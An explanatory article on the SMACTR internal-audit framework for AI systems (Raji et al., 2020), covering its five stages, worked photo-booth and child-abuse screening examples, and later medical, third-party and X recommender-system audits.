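# SMACTR: Raji et al.'s framework for internal audits of AI systems

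## What an internal audit of an AI system is

SMACTR is a procedure by which a company audits its own artificial intelligence (AI) system before launching it. The name stands for the audit's five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper for FAT*, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Barcelona in January 2020. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, the kind of company that would have to carry out such audits. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, did the work as a fellow of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google. By the week of the conference, she had moved to the AI Now Institute, according to VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap*.

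Raji et al. define accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. An algorithm cannot be answerable because it is not a moral or legal agent, but the organisation that designs or deploys it can be, through a governance structure. A governance structure is a settled way of directing and controlling the whole organisation and holding it to its purpose.

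Raji et al. use the phrase "accountability gap" in their title and abstract but do not define it in the body of the paper. According to the abstract, people who build AI systems find it hard to identify the harm a system may do before release, and after release they may be unable to trace a problem back to its source. The gap appears to be between a company's responsibility to answer for its system and the knowledge and records it would need to do so.

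### Conformance to what, and independence from whom

Raji and colleagues take their definition of "audit" from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose standard for software reviews calls an audit "an independent evaluation of conformance" of software products and processes to regulations, standards, plans and the like. IEEE (2008) does not specify how to decide whether an audit is necessary or what to do with its results. Raji and colleagues also do not address which systems a company should audit, but they do plan for the results.

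An audit for conformance needs a standard to test against, and in 2020 there was no general standard for the ethics of AI. Raji and colleagues instead use AI principles, the values that an organisation publishes for its own AI work, such as avoiding unfair bias or keeping systems under human control. At least 63 public and private initiatives had issued such statements by 2019. Critics called them vague and said they gave nobody a way to hold a company to them. Raji and colleagues accept this criticism and propose the audit partly as a remedy, since an auditor who must test a product against "fairness" has to decide what would count as failing. However, using a company's own principles as the standard makes the audit easier for a company that promises little.

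The term "independent" is harder to apply, because the auditors are employees. Professional internal auditors use it in a narrow sense. The older standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), as *Standards Update Mapping new to old* reproduces them, describe independence as freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work. To secure it, the head of audit has direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board. The IIA's 2024 standards keep the idea, and their 15 principles include board authorisation, board oversight and an independent position in the organisation. Raji and colleagues ask for a dedicated audit team and concede that its members share an interest with the people they audit, but they do not prescribe a reporting line to the board.

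### Why quality assurance and outside audits leave something over

Raji and colleagues distinguish an ethical audit from the product testing that software companies already do. An AI system can pass every engineering test and still violate the principles its maker has declared. They compare this to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. They therefore want a separate governance structure for the ethical evaluation. This structure can fit into a company's existing quality workflow, but its goal is social benefit, while routine testing focuses on accuracy or profit.

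For example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested facial analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. All three products were already on sale when they were tested in April and May 2017. Existing test sets were of little use: lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one and 86.2% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels.

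Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rate was between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company that looked only at overall accuracy might well have judged its product ready for the market. Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, later co-wrote the SMACTR paper.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. These results fit the idea that public naming led to the improvements, but five companies are too few to prove it. All three companies made their improvements after customers already had the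 products.

In an internal audit, employees of an organisation examine its own AI system. Raji and colleagues' main complaint about external audits, which outsiders conduct, is that they tend to come after the harm. They also object that outsiders can usually send inputs to a system and see the outputs, but cannot see the training data or the intermediate versions of the model, which companies often guard as trade secrets. Internal auditors can use all of this material while there is still time to change or abandon the design. Raji and colleagues do not offer internal audits as a replacement for external ones, and they expect internal audits to leave documents that external auditors can use.

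"External" covers two rather different arrangements, and Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field that Raji co-wrote, separate them by contract:

| Type | Who conducts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-party (internal) | The company's own staff | Amazon's review of a hiring algorithm, which it abandoned after finding discrimination against women |
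| Second-party | Contractors whom the company hires | The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a firm that screens job candidates |
| Third-party | Outsiders with no contract with the company | The news organisation ProPublica's analysis of a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending |

The labels matter because companies can gain by presenting one kind of audit as another. Pymetrics, another candidate-screening firm, marketed a study of its software as a third-party audit although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also note that companies seldom publish the results of internal audits, so outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone acted on them.

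### What the authors took from older industries

Raji and colleagues wanted a fixed procedure partly because people distrust audits that rest on personal judgment. They cite surveys of tax compliance in several countries, in which a fixed and vetted method was one of the best ways to get companies to respect an audit's findings and pay their taxes in full. They drew the content of the procedure from industries that had been auditing themselves for decades.

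Commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights, and its critical systems must meet a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use. Raji et al. find both encouragement and a warning in these figures. If a system fails with probability *p* in any hour, independently of every other hour, the chance of at least one failure in *n* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a billion and *n* at a billion hours, that chance is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the hours increase. Raji et al. cite the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which imply that if the probabilities of independent events add up to infinity, infinitely many of the events will occur, with probability one. A constant risk, however small, adds up in this way, and only continued work to reduce it can keep the sum finite. Raji et al., writing soon after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, therefore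 hold that safety is never finished.

Raji et al. took three tools from aerospace, including checklists and traceability. Checklists help designers remember edge cases and past failures, but people can fill them in without thinking. Raji et al. therefore advise against yes-or-no questions and say an engineer should have to describe how the team assessed a risk. Traceability means keeping a record that links each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it.

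The third tool is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which safety engineers use to list the ways a design could fail, work out the effect of each failure and rank the failures by risk. Before starting, the team reviews the literature on the technology and interviews the designers, engineers and managers. As far as the authors knew, nobody had yet applied the method to the ethical risks of AI at production scale. A small example, from two imaginary products in their paper, might begin like this:

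| System | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that screens reports of child abuse | Flags a family wrongly | Overwhelmed staff; separation of a family that could have recovered |
| Same tool | Misses a child in danger | Injury or death of a child whom staff could have rescued |
| Photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile | Misses the expression of an autistic customer | Exclusion of the customer from the service |

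The team then ranks the rows by likelihood and severity together. A missed child would probably outrank a missed smile, even if the booth failed far more often. Ranking the screening tool's two failures is harder, because a more cautious setting will usually catch more children but also wrongly flag more families. Raji and colleagues treat the choice between false positives and false negatives as a question of values, which nobody can answer without stating what the organisation or the team considers important. Engineers seldom face such a question when ranking the failures of a fuel pump, but an AI audit team needs the AI principles to answer it.

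Raji et al. took the idea of intended use from medical-device regulation. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest, and makers must control the design of each accordingly. Raji et al. applied this to software, where the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different consequences when it errs. They also adopted design controls, the documented checks that a finished device matches its intended use and that its makers have anticipated the risks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014), US makers of all higher-risk devices and some of the lowest-risk ones had to review the design formally at suitable stages, with at least one reviewer who had no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The makers kept the results in a design history file, which had to show that they had followed the approved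 plan and the regulation.

SMACTR's equivalent of a device maker's file is the algorithmic design history file, which collects the records of a system's development and audit. The device maker's file demonstrated compliance with federal law, whereas the algorithmic file is meant to show that a product agrees with the organisation's own values and that its benefits outweigh the risks the audit identified.

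The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since replaced the device rule, effective 2 February 2026. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) dropped the term "design history file" because the international standard it adopted already requires most of the contents; the law firm King & Spalding identifies the successor as the "design and development file". The new rule also changes how internal audits are treated in this industry, which served as a model for SMACTR. FDA inspectors may now read a manufacturer's own audit reports, which the old rule exempted from review, according to the questions and answers on FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*.

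Raji et al. took the auditor's right of access from finance, where internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to the information, people and records they need, including in operations that the company has outsourced. The head of audit decides how much evidence a conclusion requires. Raji et al. also took a warning from the history of the profession. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand "around the computer", and companies built controls more thoroughly into the systems only after a fraud scandal and new legislation in the 1970s.

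### Where AI development resists these methods

Aerospace and device makers work from written requirements and verify the product against them, even where they have adopted faster methods for parts of the job. AI teams mostly build and revise in short cycles, so a system may change between its audit and its launch. Raji and colleagues had no ready solution to this problem. They note that internal auditors were studying how to work in shorter cycles, and they describe their own process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which they consider a merit when the stakes are high.

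Traceability requires a written record of what the system was for, and AI developers often haven't made one, so an auditor has nothing to trace a bad output back to. The origin of a large dataset may be equally unclear, and the numerical weights inside a trained model are hard to interpret. Raji et al. suggest that auditors and engineers reconstruct the missing documents together. This makes an audit possible, though requirements written after the system is built are weaker evidence of what the team originally intended.

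Entangled data is perhaps the most awkward difficulty because it affects FMEA itself. A machine-learning model mixes all its sources of data as it learns, so a change to one can alter how the model uses the others. Engineers therefore cannot isolate the effect of an improvement, a problem known as "change anything, change everything". On an aircraft, a team can often replace a faulty part without changing the parts around it. Retraining the photo booth's model on more varied faces, however, might correct the failure in the table and introduce another elsewhere, so the auditors would have to test the whole system again. Raji and colleagues propose that teams explicitly document a model's purpose and data, which would help them spot such hazards earlier but would not remove the entanglement.

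## The five stages and the documents they produce

Raji and colleagues explain SMACTR through an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients in many industries. Its five AI principles are transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (doing no harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. Company X tries out the audit on the two products from the FMEA example above. A client called Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. ordered the smile detector for its photo booths, and a second client ordered the child-abuse screening tool, which resembles real tools that researchers and journalists have studied at length.

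Every stage produces documents. Some come from the auditors, some from the product and engineering staff (the product team, for short), and some draw on both groups:

| Stage | From the product team | From the auditors | Joint, or drawn from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of AI principles | Ethical review; social impact assessment | |
| Mapping | Records of earlier versions | Stakeholder map; interview findings | System map; first version of the FMEA |
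| Artifact collection | Model cards; datasheets; design documents | Audit checklist | |
| Testing | | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk analysis chart | |
| Reflection | | Final risk analysis; summary report | Mitigation plan; algorithmic design history file |

### Scoping

The first stage sets the purpose of the audit. The product team hands over its requirements document, or at least a project proposal, and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then review why the company wants the system and whom it is likely to affect. They also look for similar systems in the same company, at competitors and in neighbouring industries, but barely examine the system itself at this stage.

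The auditors write two documents, a social impact assessment and an ethical review. In the social impact assessment, they identify the harms that the system could cause in its setting and judge how severe each would be. They also consider its benefits, and they look at effects on areas such as people's health, property rights, communities and political systems. The assessment informs the ethical review, in which a board checks whether the proposed use fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues worry that a conventional risk assessment will overlook social harms, so they want reviewers to also ask "what if...?" questions about the wider setting.

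The review board should include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, even though the audit is otherwise internal. Engineers build their own assumptions into a system, often without knowing it, and may be poor judges of their own biases. Reviewers can give a first judgement and then consider whether they might come to regret it. The board is modelled on the ethics boards of hospitals and universities, which protect people who take part in medical research. Raji and colleagues ask the AI board to document its views but do not give it the power to stop a project.

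Scoping is quick for the photo booth, since the worst likely outcome is an inconvenienced or excluded customer. The screening tool raises more questions, because its errors are far more serious and a child-protection office could use a model in many different ways. The auditors take the harms they have identified and the severity of each into the next stage.

### Mapping

In the mapping stage, which also involves no testing, the auditors find out who is building the system and how, and secure the cooperation of the people whose time and records they will need. The stakeholder map lists these people and what each contributed, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask and the company has a record of individual responsibility. At Company X, the map mainly covers the staff on the client's project and leaves out the families the screening tool would assess. Their interests are represented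 in the ethical review, provided the company has invited people who can speak for them.

The auditors also chart how the product is developed and, if it contains several models, how those models fit together. They review any records of earlier versions, then interview the people closest to the work, covering set topics but allowing others to come up. Raji and colleagues base this on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that decisions that are each right in their own narrow context can still combine to cause a failure. At Company X, one engineer might choose a dataset of celebrity photographs because it already has labels for smiles, while another might tune the model for the best overall accuracy. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting booth could work badly for anyone who doesn't look like a celebrity. The engineers' metrics may not show such a problem, so the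 auditors should consider what those metrics leave out.

The FMEA begins at this stage, as the auditors turn the general harms from scoping into particular failures and rank them for testing. The screening tool's errors immediately threaten the principle of safety and non-maleficence. The booth's failures mainly affect customers whose expressions differ from those the model is designed to detect. Besides autistic customers, Raji and colleagues mention people from cultures with different norms about smiling in formal pictures and people who want a different kind of photograph.

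### Artifact collection

In the third stage, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should have written during development and use a checklist to record which ones exist. The checklist is also a first test of the development process, because a missing document may mean that the team skipped a step. The auditors should not begin the main review until the required documents are complete.

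If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes require the product team to write it after the fact. They can also write it themselves, but then they are assessing a document they wrote.

Raji and colleagues recommend two documents in particular, the model card and the datasheet. A model card briefly describes a trained model's intended use, its performance across groups and its limits. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains, whether it concerns people, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it, and what it is suitable for. Ideally, the product team writes both during development.

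For the photo booth, Raji et al. reuse the sample model card from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed such cards. The card describes a model that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling. The model had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so an unusually large share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their real smiles. In a photo booth, the first error would trigger the camera too early, and the second would leave a smiling customer waiting.

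Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be unsuitable for a diverse audience. They suggest using it to find "fun moments" in a collection of pictures, where a missed smile matters less. Because a photo booth serves anyone who walks in, the card gives Company X reason to doubt that the model is suitable, even before any testing.

The booth's datasheet describes CelebA, the public dataset used for the model. CelebA contains 202,599 images of faces with labels for 40 attributes, including smiling. Raji and colleagues report that 58.1% of the faces are female and 42% male, and that 77.8% belong to people aged 45 or younger. They also report that 14.2% are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but these two figures are reversed. Their source, a comparison of face datasets in *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 14.2% as the share of darker faces and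 85.8% as the share of lighter ones. Merler and colleagues add that the meanings of "darker" and "lighter" vary slightly between the datasets because the measurement methods differ.

The error would matter in a real audit. One remedy that Raji and colleagues later propose for the booth is to add images of the groups that CelebA under-represents, so a team that trusted the transposed figures would collect more lighter-skinned faces.

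The model card for the booth also warns against treating a smile as a sign that someone is happy. Later evidence supports the warning. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) examined two datasets used to train emotion-recognition software, and classed 46.5% of the images in one and 35.3% in the other as posed. When the researchers ran two emotion-recognition models on a further set of faces, a significant portion of the faces that the models labelled with negative emotions were smiling. This would be a problem for a booth that claimed to detect happiness, but a booth that only needs a pose for the camera avoids much of it.

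Raji and colleagues do not describe a model card or datasheet for the screening tool. Its datasheet would probably be harder to write, since the data would concern children and families, and the auditors would need to know how an agency obtained each record. The auditors then use what they collect for either product to help decide what to test.

### Testing

The auditors do most of their hands-on work in the fourth stage, testing. They use adversarial testing, which means trying to cause failures, starting with those that rank highest in the FMEA. They often choose inputs that combine characteristics, because a model may serve older, darker-skinned women worse than its separate results for age, skin type and sex would suggest. Auditors can also alter images in ways people wouldn't notice, as some researchers do to attack models, but they mainly look for ordinary inputs that produce bad results.

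For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues suggest counterfactual examples designed to confuse the model. An auditor might make a smiling woman in a picture look 30 years older and check whether the model still detects the smile. For the screening tool, the auditors would try a range of profiles and vary the details that correlate with membership of a vulnerable group. If two reports that differed only in the family's address received very different scores, the auditors would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to associate risk with race or poverty.

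The tests may show that the booth works worse for some groups, which puts the principle of justice, fairness and non-discrimination at risk. Both products also threaten privacy, however accurate they are, because one uses images of faces and the other data about children.

The auditors then estimate how likely each failure is from how often it occurred in the adversarial tests. This estimate can mislead because the testers deliberately chose inputs likely to cause failures. Suppose the booth misses 20% of smiles in one group of customers and 2% in everyone else. If half of the test pictures show people from that group, the booth misses 11% of the smiles in the test (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%). If the group makes up 5% of real customers, the booth misses 2.9% of smiles in use (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%). The test result overstates how often the booth fails overall, but the lower figure doesn't show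 that the booth misses one in five of the group's smiles. An auditor therefore needs each group's failure rate and its share of customers.

The ethical risk analysis chart combines this likelihood with the severity of the failure, which the auditors take from earlier work such as the social impact assessment and the interviews. Each risk receives a rating of high, mid or low. The chart below is an illustration for the photo booth, with made-up ratings:

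| Failure | Principle at risk | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the smiles of customers from a group with few pictures in the training data | Justice, fairness and non-discrimination | High | Mid: these customers cannot use the service as intended | High |
| The booth stores pictures of faces without the customers' consent | Privacy | Low | High: the customers lose control of biometric data | Mid |
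| The camera takes a picture before an older man smiles | Justice, fairness and non-discrimination | Mid | Low: he has to repeat the photograph | Low |

Raji and colleagues give no formula, such as the risk priority number that safety engineers use, for combining the two ratings, so another auditor could reasonably fill in the last column differently. The ratings are also relative to the product. If the same scale also had to cover the death of a child, all three of the photo booth's risks would probably be rated low. A company that wanted to compare its products would first need a common scale.

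### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the expectations they set during scoping, and state which principles the system may violate once it is in use. They also finish the risk analysis they began during mapping. Raji and colleagues want the final version to cover how people will actually use the system, which may differ from what its designers imagine. The data may change after launch, or people may use the system for another purpose. For example, the designers of the screening tool might intend its score as a prompt to look more closely at a report, but an overworked employee might treat it as the final decision.

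The auditors and engineers then write a mitigation plan together. It lists the most important risks and failed tests that the engineers can address, either before launch or in a later version. The aim is to reduce the risks as far as reasonably practicable.

The plan for the photo booth could include several changes:

- The engineers train a new version of the model on more diverse faces.
- Company X treats a smile as a good pose for a photograph and makes no claim about the customer's feelings.
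- The smile trigger is off by default, and a customer has to turn it on by giving permission on the screen.
- A notice tells customers how the company stores pictures of their faces and asks for their consent.

With these changes, Raji and colleagues think Company X could be confident in approving the booth. The third change probably helps the most, because any customers whose smiles the new model still misses can leave the trigger off, assuming the booth has an ordinary button. The notice helps less by itself, since it is only useful if the company stores the pictures safely.

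The screening tool has no such simple fix. A family reported for abuse can hardly choose whether the agency assesses it, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. More training data might reduce the errors, but it would not remove the trade-off between missing children at risk and wrongly flagging families. Raji and colleagues therefore say Company X might pause or even cancel the project. It would first need to examine the ethics of this use further and ask whether its team can carry out the mitigation plan.

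If Company X cancelled the tool, staff would go on screening reports without it, and they also make mistakes. To decide whether the tool's benefits outweigh its risks, the company would have to compare the tool's errors with those of the staff, and Raji and colleagues do not explain how to do this.

The stage's last two documents are the algorithmic design history file and the summary report. The file should let a reader work out what the key decisions were and when the team made them. The auditors condense it into the report, which compares their findings with the company's ethical objectives and any engineering requirements that follow from those objectives.

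### After the audit

Raji and colleagues' diagram of the process shows three steps after the audit: a go or no-go decision, design mitigations, and tracking of their implementation. The photo booth would receive a "go" with conditions, and the screening tool might receive a "no-go". The auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team, and the leadership can use the mitigation plan to decide whether to deploy the product. The auditors have no veto under the framework, so a company could complete all five stages and launch the product against their advice.

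Raji and colleagues say little about how tracking should work. Company X would need its clients' cooperation to see whether the changes lasted, because the clients will run the products. The paper does recommend adversarial testing of products already on the market, with the results going back into the FMEA.

### What the procedure leaves undecided

Raji and colleagues let the company and its industry choose which systems to audit, and they allow a lighter audit where a full one seems excessive. A company could therefore put its photo booth through all five stages, exempt its screening tool, and still truthfully say that it uses SMACTR.

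Raji and colleagues also do not say how much risk or inequality is acceptable. They note that safety engineers usually define a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and they believe that people could develop similar standards for ethics, although they call this challenging. The choice of measure can decide the result. If the new version of the booth misses 3% of women's smiles and 6% of men's, it would pass a rule that allows a difference of five percentage points, but it would fail a rule that no group's error rate may exceed another's by more than a quarter. A company that waits for the test results before choosing its rule can choose one that its product passes. Company X could prevent this by fixing the rule during scoping, but the procedure does not require it to.

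Raji and colleagues report no audit of a real product, though they call their procedure "validated". They supplement the paper with templates and a worked example for the photo booth. The example leaves out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report, the parts that would show what an audit found.

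## How later auditors used and changed it

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), written with comments from Raji, is the fullest adaptation of SMACTR. It keeps the five stages and the FMEA but changes much of what happens within them. It also draws on an audit of a real system that looks for hip fractures in X-rays, whereas the original paper included no audit of a real system.

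### What the medical version changed

Liu and colleagues drop the company's own principles as the standard because they think medical AI systems share the purpose of improving health outcomes and distributing them fairly. During scoping, their auditors work from statements of the system's intended use and intended impact. The intended use describes what the system does and where it fits into a patient's care. For the hip detector, this means finding fractures near the top of the thigh bone, after which staff admit the patient under an orthopaedic team and order more scans if necessary. The intended impact describes what should improve as a result, such as a shorter wait for surgery or fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors also name any outcome so severe that it should never happen, as hospitals do with surgery on the wrong limb.

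When a hospital audits a medical AI system, the developer no longer sets the whole standard. Regulators require the maker of a medical device to state an intended use, and the hospital can compare that statement with what it wants the system to do. Each hospital can also define its own intended impact. This partly answers the objection that a company can pass its own audit by promising little.

Hospitals carry out audits in this version as well as developers. A hospital cannot change the model, but it controls how its staff use it, and Liu and colleagues divide the work accordingly:

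| Stage | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use; anticipates the impact | Checks the intended use against its own needs; defines the impact |
| Mapping | Lists known risks of the system, including those its training data suggest | Lists risks in the medical task, including unusual patients and images |
| Artifact collection | Supplies datasheets for the training and test data | Writes a datasheet for the data from its own patients |
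| Testing | Analyses errors, compares subgroups and runs adversarial tests | Does the same, with adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, or changes its threshold or intended use | Adds human checks, limits use or withdraws the system |

Both are internal audits, since the hospital deploys the system, but the hospital does not earn money by selling it.

Liu and colleagues put less weight on insider access to a system than Raji and colleagues do. They give full access to the training data a low priority because a model can make almost no errors on that data and still do badly on new patients. They also think an auditor who can send new cases to the model and read its outputs gets most of the benefit of having the code. They do want the datasheet, because it may show which patients the training data under-represent.

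SMACTR's testing stage relies mainly on adversarial tests. Liu and colleagues' medical version begins with exploratory error analysis, in which auditors search the system's known errors for common features or surprising mistakes. They then compare error rates between subgroups, such as older and younger patients or images from different scanners. Some differences will arise by chance because the subgroups are small and numerous, so Liu and colleagues want a larger sample to confirm any finding. Adversarial tests come last, and a hospital without access to the model may be unable to run them.

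An earlier study of a system that detects collapsed lungs shows the value of using medical knowledge to choose subgroups. The researchers measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The system's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on the rest. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients who already had a diagnosis. A comparison by age or sex would probably have missed this.

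Liu and colleagues also suggest "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance that the parties agree on in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital stops using it immediately. Hard stops are optional in the medical version, but they would keep a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results. The medical version also adds a plan for the next audit to the final stage, because hospitals and their patients change.

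### The hip-fracture detector

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who co-wrote the medical version, carried out the hip audit. The developers had trained the detector on films from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They compared it with five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, on 200 films with a fracture and 200 without. The detector had an AUC of 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists, and its AUC was still 0.980 on films from Stanford University's medical centre in California.

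A hospital could easily have bought the detector on the strength of these figures. But the auditor found that abnormal bones and joints were unusually common among the errors. Some of these patients had Paget's disease, which deforms the bones. To calculate the detector's error rate on abnormal hips, the auditor then had to label all of them in the dataset. The rate was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The detector also missed some fractures that Liu and colleagues call extremely obvious.

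The overall rate hid this failure because the group was small. If abnormal hips made up 5% of the films, a 50% error rate among them would account for the whole 2.5%, so the group cannot have been larger than that. Such a small group may contain few films, which would make the 50% figure uncertain. Liu and colleagues recommend further monitoring of false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones, and would exclude these patients from the intended use if the problem proved systematic. Staff would then have to identify them before the detector processed their films, and the hospital would have to make sure that the excluded patients did not receive worse care.

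The Stanford films revealed a different problem. The detector's operating point, the score above which it reports a fracture, shifted substantially there. The AUC does not show whether the operating point is in the right place, because it depends only on how a model ranks the films. Suppose a detector reports a fracture at any score above 0.5, and every film at a new hospital receives half the score it would have received at the old one. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a fracture that would have scored 0.8 now scores 0.4, and the detector misses it. Any new hospital would therefore need to check the operating point on local patients.

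The hip audit is good evidence that an audit can find serious faults in a system that outperforms radiologists on average. It is weaker evidence for the original SMACTR, because the main discovery came from the error analysis that the medical version added.

### Ranking risks with a number

Liu and colleagues rank failures by risk priority number, which SMACTR does not include. Safety engineers usually calculate this number by multiplying ratings of how severe a failure would be, how often it would occur and how easily staff would detect it before it caused harm. The hip audit left out the detection rating because most of the failures were hard for staff to detect, so the rating would have been nearly the same for each.

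The audit rated severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. Severity ranged from failures that caused no injury and needed no intervention (1) to failures that could injure or kill someone (4). Occurrence ranged from no more than once in six months (1) to several times a day (4).

If the detector misses a fracture once a year and the patient dies, the failure scores 4 × 1 = 4. If the result appears a few seconds late several times a day without affecting anyone's care, that failure also scores 1 × 4 = 4. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would still produce a tie, with both failures scoring 5.

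The tie arises because the ratings rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. A fault that occurs three times a day occurs about 550 times in six months, yet its rating is only four times that of a fault that occurs once.

Liu and colleagues warn that the risk priority number does not measure safety, and that auditors should not set a score below which they accept a risk. Liu and colleagues use the number to decide which risks need urgent attention and as a baseline for later audits. As the tie shows, even this limited use needs further judgement, such as a rule that the more severe failure comes first. The ratings are subjective, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA results in medicine can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

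### Further audits in hospitals

Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) planned a second medical audit, of DERM, an AI system from Skin Analytics that helps to prioritise patients with suspected skin cancer. University Hospitals Birmingham, part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), was already using it. Their protocol, *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, has the same main title as the paper on the original method. They planned to take DERM through all five stages and interview the participants about whether the method helped them to detect and report safety problems. They described this as the first of several audits, but they do not appear to have published its results.

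There is some evidence that hospital audits took place. In November 2022, the AI and Digital Healthcare Group, which brings together staff from the Birmingham hospitals and the University of Birmingham, told a parliamentary inquiry into AI governance that it had carried out medical algorithmic audits in the NHS. The group said the audits were valuable but took a lot of staff time and required new skills. It did not name the systems or describe any findings, but it recommended a public database of medical AI that would include audit results.

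People who helped design the medical version carried out the hip audit and, it seems, the Birmingham ones, so other hospitals might find the work harder. Liu and colleagues leave open who should conduct the audits, because the work requires both clinical and computing skills, which medical schools do not usually teach together.

### Taking the method outside the company

Some later researchers wanted a method that external auditors could also use. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, call SMACTR a major contribution but criticise it for covering only internal audits and one part of a system's life. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Raji and colleagues also recommend testing products after launch. Benbouzid and colleagues also doubt that an audit against principles an organisation has chosen for itself can establish whether a system is ethical.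 They base their own procedure on a framework from ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, and take their risk questions from a European Commission checklist. Their trials in two organisations tested this competing method, not SMACTR.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) build on SMACTR more directly in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They say their framework puts into practice both SMACTR and a later method for checking compliance with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They call their approach "assurance" because they want a continuing effort to improve a system, and they associate "audit" with finding fault after launch. The framework gives assessors a chart of who is responsible for each stage of the work, questions for each of those people, a rubric of good practice and a report template. The rubric is an important change because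 it replaces each company's own principles with a common standard.

Kim and colleagues use "third-party" loosely, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This would include a consultant the company pays, and perhaps an employee in a separate audit department. Neither would be a third party as Costanza-Chock and colleagues use the term.

Kim and colleagues tested the framework on software that tags documents at a large private firm and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The trials identified problems specific to each system, and showed that assessors need flexibility and must time their assessments well. But the researchers ran both trials themselves, and the experts gave opinions on the framework without running a full assessment. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their evidence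 as early and call for larger and longer studies. They do not try to prove that a better development process causes better outcomes.

An outside auditor may still lack the necessary access, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found when they examined the recommender system that chooses and orders the posts users see on the social network X. X voluntarily published much of the system's code in 2023 and released a major update in 2025. The company said the first release would help outsiders work out what users would probably see.

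The code has about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They set aside code that the live system no longer used. They found 13 dead ends, where the live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, but X can replace that number in the live system. X's language model, Grok, also labels posts. The release shows that the recommender uses these labels, but not how Grok produces them. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

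Bekavac and Mayer compare their list of dead ends to what SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages would produce if auditors could not speak to engineers or see hidden settings. An internal auditor could ask an engineer what value X uses instead of 0.75. The study supports Raji and colleagues' claim that insiders can find out more, but it does not show that anyone at X has asked such questions or acted on the answers.

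The result need not conflict with the view of Liu and colleagues that auditors can manage without the code. A hospital can run a complete system on patients whose diagnoses it already knows, but an outsider can't run X's recommender as it works for users because the release lacks some of the necessary parts.

### Citations and official interest

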